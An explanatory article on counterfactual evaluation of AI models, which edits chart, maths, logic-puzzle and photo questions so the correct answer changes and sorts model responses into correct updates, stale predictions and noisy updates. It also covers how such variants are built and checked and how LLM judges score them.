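# Measuring whether an AI model changes its answer when the evidence changes

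## What is being measured, in one small example

Counterfactual evaluation tests an AI model by changing the evidence in a question so that the correct answer changes, then checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Researchers use it on models that answer questions about charts, photographs, documents, program code and mathematics. It compares a model's answers to two or more versions of the same question, while an ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) only marks each answer right or wrong.

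Take a bar chart of sales at four shops, with the question "Which shop sold most?"

| Shop | Sales in the original chart | Sales in the changed chart |
|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 50 |
| East | 40 | 60 |
| South | 30 | 30 |
| West | 20 | 20 |

North has the tallest bar in the original chart, and the model answers "North". Someone then raises East's figure from 40 to 60, redraws the chart and asks the same question again. East now has the tallest bar. If the model answers "East", it has made a correct update. If it answers "North" again, that is a stale prediction: the answer is wrong, and it repeats what the model answered before. If it answers "South", it has given up its old answer and still got the question wrong, which is a noisy update. ("West" would be a noisy update as well.)

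An ordinary test would score both "North" and "South" as zero, but they are different mistakes. "North" was right for the earlier chart, so repeating it suggests that East's taller bar had no effect on the answer. "South" is wrong for both charts. In that case the model did change its answer, perhaps because it misread the new bars, or perhaps by chance.

The original is the unmodified question with its chart. A variant is a copy in which someone has changed the evidence and worked out the correct answer again. The gold answer is the answer that counts as correct, which is "North" for the original and "East" for this variant. If the gold answer were not updated, "East" would count as wrong for this variant and "North" as right. An original and all its variants make up a family.

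The shop family could have many more members. Raising West to 70 would change the gold answer to "West". Raising North to 80 would change the chart but not the gold answer, so a model that repeats "North" would be correct. A prediction is stale only if it is both repeated and wrong.

*CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the three labels in a study of how vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answer questions about charts. It also introduced the term conditional variant accuracy, which means the share of variants a model answers correctly, counting only the families whose original it answered correctly. The other families are excluded because a model that could not read the first chart has no correct answer to update.

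The idea is much older than the labels. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, matched questions with pairs of similar photographs that call for different answers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked the experts who build a test to make small edits to their own examples, usually so that the gold answer changes. They called the edited versions of an example its contrast set.

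Papers still use different terms, and the terms don't always mean the same thing. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) sorts answers to edited images into correct, prior-following and other. A prior-following answer is the one general knowledge would lead you to expect, whereas a stale prediction is the one this particular model gave last time. The two are often the same. In the shop example, only the idea of a stale prediction applies, because nobody has general expectations about which of four invented shops sells most.

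### Edits that should change the answer, and edits that should not

Suppose someone leaves East's sales unchanged but recolours the bars, or rewords the question as "Which of these shops had the highest sales?" The gold answer is still "North", and a good model should still give it. Recolouring and rewording are answer-preserving edits here, while raising East to 60 is an answer-changing edit.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built both kinds into CheckList, a method for testing language models. They took the idea from software engineering, where engineers often cannot tell what the right output is for a given input but can tell whether and how the output should change when the input does. For example, a tester might swap one place name for another in a tweet to an airline, which should not change the model's judgement of the tweet's mood. Or the tester might add "You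 are lame." to the end, after which the model should not rate the tweet as more positive.

In programming questions, the two kinds of edit can look alike because each changes only a few words. In *DS-1000*, a set of data-science problems, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) changed "Create a 5x5 matrix" to "I need a matrix sized 5x5", and the reference solution stayed the same. In other problems they asked for the minimum instead of the maximum, so the reference solution had to change.

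A model should keep its answer after an answer-preserving edit because people phrase the same request in different ways and should not get conflicting answers as a result, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Question, Different Answers*. After an answer-changing edit, keeping the same answer is a mistake. A model that answers "North" to every question about shops would be useless, yet it would pass any number of rewording tests. Only a variant with a different gold answer would reveal the problem.

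Training a model to ignore small changes and respond to large ones doesn't solve this, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered only 20 pixels to turn an image of a handwritten 3 into one that people read as a 5. Models trained to resist small disturbances still answered "3". In the shop chart, raising East's bar from 49 to 51 is barely visible but changes the correct answer, while turning the bars on their sides alters nearly every pixel and leaves the answer the same.

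Whether an edit changes the answer depends on the question. Raising West's sales from 20 to 25 changes the answer to "How much did West sell?" but not to "Which shop sold most?" Rewording can also change a question's meaning by accident, since "Which shop did best?" might be about profit or growth. To catch such changes, Faghih and colleagues checked every paraphrase twice, once with a language model acting as judge and once with a separate model that tested whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other.

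A careful test therefore scores the two kinds of edit separately. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) divides its pairs of images by whether the gold answer changed. If it did, the model makes a "correct flip" when it gets both images right. If it did not, the model makes a "false flip" when it changes its answer anyway. Counting changed answers without this division would reward a model that gives a new answer whenever the image changes.

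### What one correct answer leaves open

The model correctly answered "North" for the original chart. Ideally, it compared the four bars and named the tallest, but the answer alone doesn't establish that, because the model could have reached it in at least three other ways.

One is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when the test conditions get harder. The paper's best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows as long as they stand on grass, because it has learned to detect the grass. The paper also repeats an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. In the shop chart, the bars happen to run from tallest to shortest, so a model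 that always names the leftmost shop gets "North" without comparing any bars.

Testing on held-back questions does not catch this, because developers usually draw the training and test questions from the same collection. If the tallest bar tends to come first in one set, it tends to come first in the other. A question's wording alone can also suggest the answer. Goyal and colleagues found that in an early collection of questions about photographs, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A model could get those questions right without seeing the photographs. Goyal and colleagues used the paired photographs to address this. When the same question has two different gold answers, a model that uses only the question must get one of them wrong.

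The answer may also come from memory. Test contamination means that benchmark questions are in a model's training data, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, consider contamination almost inevitable because developers train on nearly all the text they can find, including published tests. Lai and colleagues report that GitHub, the code-sharing site, holds several thousand copies of the solutions to one popular set of 100 exercises. If the shop chart came from a published benchmark, a model might have learned the answer "North" along with the question.

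A model can also answer correctly from memory when the test hasn't leaked. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) give the example of a picture of an ordinary ostrich and another edited to show three legs, each paired with a question about how many legs the animal has. A model can correctly answer "two" for the ordinary ostrich from general knowledge of birds, without using the picture.

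Then there is luck. With four shops to choose from, a blind guess is right one time in four.

Chance also affects a model's answers because of how language models produce text. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore give different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of this sampling randomness. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output fully repeatable.

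In practice, results can still vary from run to run at temperature zero, as both *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found. The former attributes this to computing details such as rounding and the way servers batch requests. That paper studied agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, so small differences could grow. A one-word answer about a bar chart may well vary less, but it would be unwise to assume that it never varies.

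The changed chart separates some of these possibilities. A model that compares the bars will answer "East". A model that names the leftmost shop and a model that memorised the published answer will both answer "North", so a stale prediction alone doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut or its memory. Jiang and colleagues state that their labels describe what a model answered, not why.

A correct update doesn't prove that the model read the chart, either. Suppose a model cannot tell North's bar from East's and picks one of the two at random each time. One time in four, it will answer "North" to the original and "East" to the variant, which looks the same as reading both charts correctly. Adding more variants to the family makes this less likely, but it cannot rule out that the model is using a rule of thumb that happens to fit all of them. Gardner and colleagues concede that contrast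 sets in general can show that a model lacks an ability but cannot confirm that it has it.

This suggests that researchers should first make variants with trustworthy gold answers, then sort the model's responses into correct updates, stale predictions and noisy updates. Next, they should choose the denominator, which can be every variant or only those in families whose original the model got right, and compare the resulting figure with chance. They should look for causes last, because there is little point in explaining why a model stuck to "North" if it would have answered "South" on the next run.

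## Making variants with a known correct answer

Making a variant of the shop chart is easy because the four sales figures are in the table. Most published charts exist only as images, so a researcher who wants to change the data must work out the original data, then write code that draws a similar chart from new numbers.

Jiang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, for most of this work and had people check the difficult cases. They started from three existing benchmarks: ChartQA (mostly conventional charts), CharXiv (figures from scientific papers) and ChartMuseum (which includes maps, timelines and infographics).

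### From one image to ten new charts

GPT-5.2 first converts the chart into a list of its data and a Python function that draws the chart from any data in the same format. For the shop chart, the list would hold the names and the figures 50, 40, 30 and 20, while the function would hold the colours, fonts and layout. Changing 40 to 60 in the list and running the function again would produce the variant. If the bar heights were written into the drawing code instead, changing the list would not change the chart.

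The first attempt rarely matches the original, so GPT-5.2 compares its drawing with the source image, lists the differences, and revises the data and code, up to five times. It then accepts the result, rejects it, or passes it to a person.

Four of the paper's authors reviewed the charts. They dealt with problems such as overlapping labels, unreadable values and missing legends. They accepted a chart with the wrong font if it kept everything the question needed. All four first judged a sample of ChartMuseum charts independently and discussed their disagreements. After that, only one person reviewed each chart, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would have disagreed across the full set.

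For each accepted chart, GPT-5.2 wrote a program that generates new data. The program takes a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, so seed 3 always gives the same chart. Jiang and colleagues ran every program with seeds 0 to 9 to get ten variants. The new data had to keep the same format but substantially change the values, rankings or trends, because a little random noise would leave most answers unchanged. One variant can change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a model's mistake. For example, East might overtake North while South's sales collapse.

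Finally, GPT-5.2 writes a function that computes the gold answer from the data. For "Which shop sold most?", the function would find the largest figure and return the name beside it. A function that always returned "North" would be right for the original but wrong for the variant, so the instructions prohibited copying the original answer into the function. The question normally keeps its exact wording, with small edits only if the new data would make it unanswerable. The model under test receives the image and the question, but not the data or the code.

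This method produces 4,400 gold answers with little effort, but the function works from the data rather than the picture. If a seed gave North 50 and East 50.2, the function would return "East", although nobody could see the difference. A mistake in the function could also make the gold answers wrong for all ten variants of a question.

Jiang and colleagues kept 440 of the 462 questions they sampled, covering 321 of the 335 charts (95.8%). They lost no charts from ChartQA, two of 150 from CharXiv, and 12 of 110 (11%) from ChartMuseum. The two CharXiv plots were too dense to read values from. Most of the lost ChartMuseum charts had unusual designs that the drawing software could not reproduce reliably, such as energy-flow diagrams with many interconnected paths. The results may not carry over to charts like these, and this limitation matters more for ChartMuseum than the overall figure suggests.

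### Why redraw a chart without changing it

The original chart is often a blurry image copied from a website or a paper, while the variant is a sharp image generated by the drawing code. Even if only one number in the data has changed, the two images may also differ in font, line thickness and resolution. When a model gets the original right and the variant wrong, the cause could be either the new data or the new drawing.

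The reconstruction, which is the original chart redrawn from code with its data unchanged, separates these two explanations. It differs from the original only in appearance and from the variant only in its data. Suppose a model answers "North" to the original shop chart but "South" to the reconstruction, where the labels are too small. A wrong answer to the variant would then be poor evidence that the model failed to account for East's new sales.

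Redrawing can also make a chart easier to read. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini had to find where two curves on a power-system chart came closest together. It answered "about 440 MW" for the original chart and "200 MW", the correct answer, for the redrawn one.

The reconstruction also helps check the answer code. Jiang and colleagues marked answers to the originals against the benchmarks' published answers, and answers to the reconstructions and variants against those their code computed. The original and the reconstruction should have the same gold answer. If they don't, a model that reads both charts perfectly will still be marked wrong on one of them.

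Two other problems remain. "North" is still the right answer on the reconstruction, so a model that memorised that answer will pass. The reconstruction also doesn't contain the new data, so it cannot show whether that data made the question harder.

Jiang and colleagues had people check how faithful the reconstructions were for all 98 ChartMuseum charts they kept, which covered 142 families. Every reconstructed chart had small differences in style, but none had a serious fault. In all 142 families, the reconstruction kept the evidence and the question could still be answered. The reviewers judged 138 families to be about as difficult as before, two easier and two harder. This is good evidence for the reconstructions, but it doesn't cover the variants, which can have different problems.

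Jiang and colleagues also tested whether sharper images were raising scores. Five GPT models had averaged 51.4% on the ChartMuseum originals and 53.5% on the reconstructions. When the reconstructions were shrunk to 75% of their width and height, the average fell to 51.3%, and at 50% it was 51.1%. These drops are consistent with resolution explaining the advantage, but the advantage was only about three questions per model out of 142, and not every model followed the pattern. GPT-5.4 mini scored the same on the half-size images as on the full-size ones. In this test, redrawing had little effect on average scores in either direction.

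### Three other ways to make variants

Charts are difficult because the underlying data are missing. The text of a logic puzzle contains everything needed to find the answer, and a program can check every possible solution.

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a generator that creates these puzzles and then edits them. In one example, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, meaning that they are the same kind. If Jacob is telling the truth, both are knights. If Jacob is lying, he is a knave and they are different kinds, so Oliver is again a knight. Oliver's statement must therefore be true, and Jacob is a knave.

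The generator then changes one detail so that Oliver says he and Jacob are both knights. Oliver is still a knight by the same reasoning, but now Jacob must be one too.

After each edit, a solver tries every combination of knights and knaves, from four for two people to 256 for eight. The generator keeps the edited puzzle only if exactly one combination fits the statements and that combination differs from the original solution. Otherwise it tries another edit, up to 2,000 times. Replacing a person's whole statement always produced a valid variant eventually. Changing a single claim inside a statement worked for all seven- and eight-person puzzles but only 76% of two-person puzzles, because short puzzles offer few alternatives.

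In *DYNAMATH*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of problems by writing a separate Python program for each of 501 maths questions with pictures. They took 227 of the questions from existing datasets and collected or wrote the other 274. Students first noted how they would solve each question, and the programs followed those notes. Each program picks new conditions at random and computes the answer. The programs for 470 of the questions also draw a new picture, while the other 31 keep the picture and change the text.

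The programs can change numbers, shapes, colours, types of function, mathematical operations, the structure of a network, or everyday details such as the dates on a calendar. Zou and colleagues ran each program ten times to produce 5,010 questions. Since the same program draws every version of a picture, the versions share a style and can be compared without a separate reconstruction. The drawback is that writing the programs takes a lot of work. Zou and colleagues hoped that language models would eventually do some of this work, which is roughly how Jiang and colleagues used them for charts.

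In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 PhD students to edit 279 competition problems by hand. The problems came from the hardest level of MATH, a widely used benchmark. Each problem has a simple variant, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, which it doesn't. Every edit had to change the answer while changing as little text as possible.

In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and ten of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices, of which 20 qualify (any of the ten people can present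 second, and their two neighbours can present in either order), so the answer is 1/36.

A second annotator checked the answer to every edited problem. Huang and colleagues also ran o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the problems and rechecked every case where its answer differed from the annotators'. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it would miss any that the model and the annotators both made.

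| Design | How the variants are made | Does the gold answer always change? | Is difficulty held steady? | Variants per original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Code from a language model, with human review | No | No | 10 |
| Xie and colleagues | Automatic edits, checked by a solver | Yes | Roughly | 2, plus 4 that change only the wording |
| Zou and colleagues | A hand-written program for each question | No | No | 10 |
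| Huang and colleagues | Edits by hand | Yes | Simple edits roughly; hard edits are harder on purpose | 2 |

### Whether the answer must change

Results are easier to interpret when every variant's correct answer is different from the original's, because a model that repeats its correct answer to the original is then always wrong. Otherwise, some repeated answers will be correct by coincidence. For example, in one question, Zou and colleagues ask whether a V-shaped graph is differentiable (has a well-defined slope) at zero. The answer is "no" when the point of the V is at zero and "yes" when it is anywhere else, so most of the variants share an answer.

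*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic, but some answers stay the same. If plus and times swap meanings, for example, 2 + 2 is still 4. Depending on the rule, between 0% and 65% of questions keep their original answer. O'Brien and colleagues include these questions because the new rule still applies to them, because dropping them would leave too few questions about some rules, and because models might otherwise pick up that the ordinary answer is never correct.

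The last reason is strong for their benchmark, where a prompt can include hundreds of solved examples, but weaker for the chart tests, where a model sees one chart at a time and has no pattern to pick up. Unchanged answers can also raise scores considerably. Models that had seen no examples of the new rule got up to about 20% of the questions right by doing ordinary arithmetic, but none got more than 0.4% when questions with unchanged answers were excluded.

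A sensible compromise is to keep both the variants that change the correct answer and those that don't, and record which is which. Jiang and colleagues keep every variant, including those with the same gold answer as the original, and count a correct answer to any of them as a correct update, so a model could get credit for some updates without looking at the new chart. But a set in which every answer changes can't show whether a model changes its answer when it shouldn't. In one CharXiv family, the gold answer was the same line on the original and the variant, but three models that had answered the original correctly all switched to the same wrong line.

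### When a variant becomes harder by accident

In one ChartMuseum family, a model has to say when an index of metals prices peaked. In the original chart, the peak is in May 2024, which is labeled on the axis. In one variant, the peak moves to December 2024. The axis labels only every third month, so the nearest labels are November 2024 and February 2025. To answer correctly, a model has to find the peak and then work out the unlabeled month.

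GPT-5.4 answered December. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered November, the nearest label. Both identified that the peak had moved to late 2024, so they had used some of the new evidence. Their error was in a step that the original did not require.

Jiang and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, since new data can reveal weaknesses that the original chart doesn't test. That is fair if the aim is to find out what models get wrong, but it is a problem if the aim is to show that a model can't repeat its original success on the variant, because the two tasks are no longer the same. When only every third month is labeled, a peak moved to a random month will land on an unlabeled one two times out of three. Moving it to a labeled month, such as August, would have tested the same update without the extra step.

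Difficulty drifts this way whenever a program picks new values without regard to how awkward they are. People who write maths problems tend to choose numbers that work out neatly, and random numbers usually don't. Zou and colleagues attribute 18.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors to calculation, and they suspect their randomly generated numbers were a large part of the reason. One of their programs fills a three-by-three matrix with entries such as −7.4 and 8.3, which requires much more arithmetic than a textbook exercise with small whole numbers. In charts, new values may make two lines cross or leave the tallest bar only just taller than the next.

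Xie and colleagues limit the drift by keeping the number of people the same and capping how complicated a statement can be. Huang and colleagues measure the effect of added difficulty by making both simple and hard edits. On their 279 problems, o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. All the edited problems had new answers, so a new answer alone can't explain the drop. With only the hard edits, readers could easily have mistaken the lower score for a general inability to cope with changed questions.

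A variant can also be easier than the original. For example, raising East's sales to 90 would make the tallest bar easier to spot. An average over many variants may hide both increases and decreases in difficulty, so it is worth comparing difficulty family by family.

### How many variants to make

A model that picks at random between the two tallest bars has a one in four chance of getting both the original chart and a single variant right. With ten variants, its chance of getting all eleven charts right is one in 2,048.

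Ten variants of one chart are less informative than ten different charts because the variants share a layout, a question and a piece of answer code. If the question is ambiguous, all ten variants probably are too. Also, about 7% of the programs that Zou and colleagues wrote can produce no more than ten distinct questions. Ten variants per original is reasonable when they take little effort to make, but when people have to write them, as in the work of Huang and colleagues, the effort is better spent on covering more originals.

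### Checking a set of variants

When software changes the numbers in a word problem, the gold answer used for scoring can be correct for the new numbers but wrong for the question the model sees. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The new version has 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, so the total is 36. If a careless edit said that she sold "5 clips in May", the total would be 35 but the gold answer would still be 36, and a model that answered correctly would get no credit.

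A number can also appear twice. If a problem mentions two people per boat in one sentence and again in the next, changing only the first leaves a contradiction. Barker and colleagues look for repeated numbers that were left unchanged. They also check that the formula they extracted from each problem gives the original answer before they put new numbers into it. After all their checks, they kept only 732 of 1,885 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with fairly varied wording, but at least 94% from two sets of shorter, more regular problems. Strict checking makes the remaining variants more trustworthy, but the problems that pass may not be typical of the benchmark they came from.

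These cases suggest a short checklist for anyone auditing a set of variants:

- Run the answer code on the unchanged data. It should give the published answer.
- Have someone answer a sample of variants using only what the model will see, without the data or the gold answer. This catches values that nobody can read and questions with more than one defensible answer.
- Look for anything left over from the original, such as an old number in the text or a chart title that describes the old trend.
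- Record whether each gold answer changed.
- Compare each variant's difficulty with the original's. Check whether the answer still has a label, how close the runner-up is, and whether the question now needs an extra step.
- If the variants come from new drawing code, test the models on a reconstruction too.
- Report how many originals dropped out, and what kind they were.

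## Sorting each response into correct update, stale prediction or noisy update

Two comparisons are enough to label a model's answer to a variant. The first is with the variant's gold answer, and the second, needed only if the answer is wrong, is with the same model's answer to the original.

Jiang and colleagues apply the labels only to families in which the model answered the original correctly. For a variant in such a family, let *a* be the model's answer to the original, *b* its answer to the variant, and *g* the variant's gold answer.

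| Label | Does *b* match *g*? | Does *b* repeat *a*? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct update (CU) | Yes | Doesn't matter |
| Stale prediction (SP) | No | Yes |
| Noisy update (NU) | No | No |

Each of the three rates is the number of variants with that label divided by *N*, the total number of variants in those families. An answer is either right or wrong, and a wrong answer either repeats *a* or doesn't, so every variant gets exactly one label and CU + SP + NU = 1.

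Suppose a model answers 60 originals correctly and each has ten variants, so *N* is 600. If 420 of its answers are correct updates, 60 are stale and 120 are noisy, the CU, SP and NU rates are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. The CU rate equals conditional variant accuracy. Because the three rates add up to one, a lower SP rate is not always an improvement. If the model replaced all its stale answers with new wrong ones, SP would fall to zero and NU would rise to 0.30, but CU would stay at 0.70.

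### Judging whether an answer is right

To sort each response, Jiang and colleagues first extracted its answer. They had asked each model for a brief rationale followed by a final answer between two markers. They scored only the marked answer, or the final text of the response if the markers were missing.

The rationale therefore does not affect the label. In the metals-price family, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer of November is labeled a noisy update, even though its rationale put the peak "around November–December 2024", a range that includes the correct month.

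Extracting the answer is harder when a model responds freely, because one response can contain both the old answer and the new one. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), which examines how models respond to evidence that contradicts what they learned in training, avoids this problem by making every question multiple choice. The model must pick the answer it gave from memory, the answer in the new evidence, or "Uncertain". This makes the responses easy to label, but it also rules out most noisy updates, because the model has no third substantive answer to choose.

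Jiang and colleagues kept free-form answers and used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge. Given the question, the gold answer and the model's answer, the judge outputs yes if the two answers are equivalent and no if they aren't. Differences in capitalization, number format or units don't count if the meaning is the same. Names, categories, exact dates and labelled years must match. If the question requires several items, the answer must include all of them and add nothing contradictory.

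For values read off an axis, the judge may accept a close approximation if nobody could see the difference at the chart's resolution. The rule is sensible, but the judge doesn't receive the chart, so it has to guess the axis range. If the gold answer is 60 and the model answers 61, the difference is invisible on an axis that runs from 0 to 1,000 but obvious on one that runs from 55 to 65.

To find out how much the choice of judge matters, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini rescore all 25,560 ChartMuseum answers. Any two of the three judges agreed on 98.05% to 98.21% of the answers. All three agreed on 97.19% and disagreed on the other 720 or so. Average conditional variant accuracy was between 0.511 and 0.513 with each judge.

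So swapping one of these judges for another would hardly change the overall results. But agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since all three could make the same mistake, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checks by people would still be desirable. The agreement figures cover only the first comparison, between the model's answer and the gold answer, because the second comparison uses no judge.

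### When a repeated answer is worded differently

Jiang and colleagues judge correctness by meaning, but they decide whether a wrong answer repeats the earlier one by comparing the wording. They first normalise both texts, removing superficial differences in how they are written, and count the answer as changed unless the normalised texts are identical.

Suppose a chart shows that a shop sold 1,500 items, and the model correctly answers "1,500". In the variant, the shop sold 2,100.

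| Answer to the variant | Does it mean 2,100? | Is the text the same as "1,500"? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | Yes | Not checked | Correct update |
| 2.1 thousand | Yes | Not checked | Correct update |
| 1,500 | No | Yes | Stale prediction |
| 1.5 thousand | No | No | Noisy update |
| 1,800 | No | No | Noisy update |

"1.5 thousand" is the old answer in different words, but it gets the same label as "1,800", which is a new answer. Normalisation usually removes things like capitals, spaces and punctuation, which wouldn't turn "1.5 thousand" into "1,500".

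This mistake almost always goes in one direction, because differently worded answers often mean the same thing, while identical answers to the same question rarely mean different things. The SP rate is therefore best read as a minimum and the NU rate as a maximum. The mistake doesn't affect their total, which is the overall error rate.

A model that always answers in the same terse format will have more of its repeats detected than one that varies its phrasing, so part of a difference in SP between two models could come from writing style. Style should have almost no effect on questions where the answers are short and fixed, such as "North".

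One remedy is to check whether the model's two answers are equivalent by converting numbers to a common format and requiring them to be equal, and using the judge only for names and phrases. This would be safer than having the judge compare every pair, which would need only one extra call for each wrong answer but would cause a new problem because the judge tolerates approximate values. If the gold answer changed from 1,500 to 1,600 and the model's answer changed from "1,500" to "1,520", a lenient judge might call that a repeat, even though the model had moved towards the new value.

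This problem was more severe in earlier work on text. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, gave a model a question and a passage containing the answer, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, date or number. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage gives the answer as Germany and the edited one gives it as Taiwan, but the model answers "Germany" both times.

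Longpre and colleagues used exact matching for both comparisons, so a reworded answer could count as neither the old answer nor the new one. They read 40 of the answers that had matched neither and found that eight had been misclassified. Three were rewordings of the original answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five were rewordings of the new answer, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". A judge like the one Jiang and colleagues used would probably have recognized the five new answers, but their text comparison could still miss the three original ones.

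Another five answers differed from the expected one but were reasonable. One edited passage said that Abby graduated from Canberra and earned her master's degree at Georgia State. The question was where she went to college, the gold answer was "Canberra", and the model answered "georgia state university". Better matching would not fix this, because the question has two defensible answers and the gold answer contains only one.

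### When the correct answer has not changed

Jiang and colleagues include variants with an unchanged gold answer when they compute the rates of correct updates, stale predictions and noisy updates, because the chart still differs from the original. This can distort all three rates.

Suppose North is still the highest seller in three of the ten variants of the shop chart. That would be typical, because if each of the four shops is equally likely to come first in a new chart, North will stay first in a quarter of them on average. A model that ignores the new charts and always answers "North" will be right on those three variants and stale on the other seven. It scores CU 0.3 and SP 0.7, so it gets credit for updating correctly 30% of the time although it never changed its answer.

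A second model might change its answer on every variant. On the seven variants that require a new answer, it gets three right and four wrong. It is also wrong on the three variants where it should have kept "North", so it scores CU 0.3 and NU 0.7. The first model has the same CU rate but gets none of the seven right.

Separating the variants by whether the gold answer changed removes the confusion:

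| Model's answer to the variant | Gold answer changed | Gold answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct update | Correctly kept |
| Wrong, and repeats its earlier answer | Stale prediction | Cannot happen |
| Wrong, and differs from its earlier answer | Noisy update | Wrongly changed |

The middle cell on the right is empty because the earlier answer was correct and still is, so repeating it can't be wrong unless the scoring is inconsistent. Unchanged gold answers therefore cap the SP rate. In a family where three of the ten gold answers stay the same, SP can't exceed 0.7, however often the model repeats its earlier answers. Two benchmarks with different shares of unchanged answers would give different SP rates even for a model that behaved identically on both.

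The bottom right cell includes the CharXiv family where GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all switched from the right line to the same wrong one. The lines are labelled with values of a parameter, λ, and the models changed their answer from 0.13 to 0.30. These are noisy updates by the formal definition, although the correct answer for the new chart was still 0.13.

Across all the variants of that chart, the proprietary models scored CU 0.30, NU 0.70 and SP 0.00. The SP score of zero is hard to interpret without the table's two columns. If the gold answer was 0.13 in every variant, no model could have made a stale prediction, but if it changed in some of them, the zero would be evidence that the models did not repeat their old answer. Splitting the results by whether the gold answer changed needs no new model runs, since the gold answers are already recorded.

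The same problem arises when researchers edit the numbers in maths questions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were recalling answers to school word problems. They took problems that a model could solve without writing out its reasoning, changed one number in each, and measured how often the model still gave the original problem's correct answer. On the English problems, the largest model they tested gave the original answer 32% of the time without written reasoning and 20% with it.

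Each edit was supposed to change the answer, but a check with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that about 10% did not. Liu and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on memorisation. If a tenth of the English edits left the answer unchanged and the model got all of those right, half of the 20% memorisation figure would be correct answers. Liu and colleagues also gave the model ten attempts at each problem. A single match may have been enough to count, which would be another reason to treat the figures as a maximum.

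### Questions with only two possible answers

Some questions can't produce all three labels. For example, the answer to "Did North sell more than East?" is yes for the original shop chart and no for the variant in which East overtakes North. If a model correctly answers "yes" for the original, the only wrong answer it can give for the variant is "yes" again, which is a stale prediction, so a noisy update is impossible.

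If the gold answer instead stays at "yes", the only possible error is to switch to "no", so every error is noisy. With two options, the split between stale and noisy errors therefore depends entirely on how many gold answers changed and gives no further information about how the model goes wrong.

A random guess is more likely to be a noisy update when a question has more options. If the gold answer changes and a model guesses at random among *k* options, it has a 1/*k* chance of a correct update, a 1/*k* chance of repeating its earlier answer, and a (*k* − 2)/*k* chance of a noisy update. With two options, half of the guesses are stale and none are noisy. With four, a quarter are stale and half are noisy. A higher SP rate on a yes/no test than on a four-option test therefore doesn't by itself show that the first model is more inclined to keep its earlier answer.

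Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran a yes/no test of this kind on photographs. They took questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a picture, and kept only those whose answer was yes. An image-editing model then replaced the object with an unrelated one and left the rest of the scene unchanged, so the correct answer became no. After discarding failed edits and checking the rest by hand, they had 117 pictures.

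| Model | Share of edited pictures for which it still answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% |

These figures differ from SP rates because they also include cases where the model got the original picture wrong. The difference should be small, because the same models answered "yes" to between 93% and 99% of the POPE questions before the edits, so nearly every "yes" after the swap repeated the model's earlier answer.

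The results are solid evidence that all these models often failed to detect that the object was gone. But they can't show whether the models make noisy updates, because a yes-or-no question rules those out. If the question had been "What is on the bench?", some of the models that answered "yes" might have named the old object, and others might have named something in neither picture.

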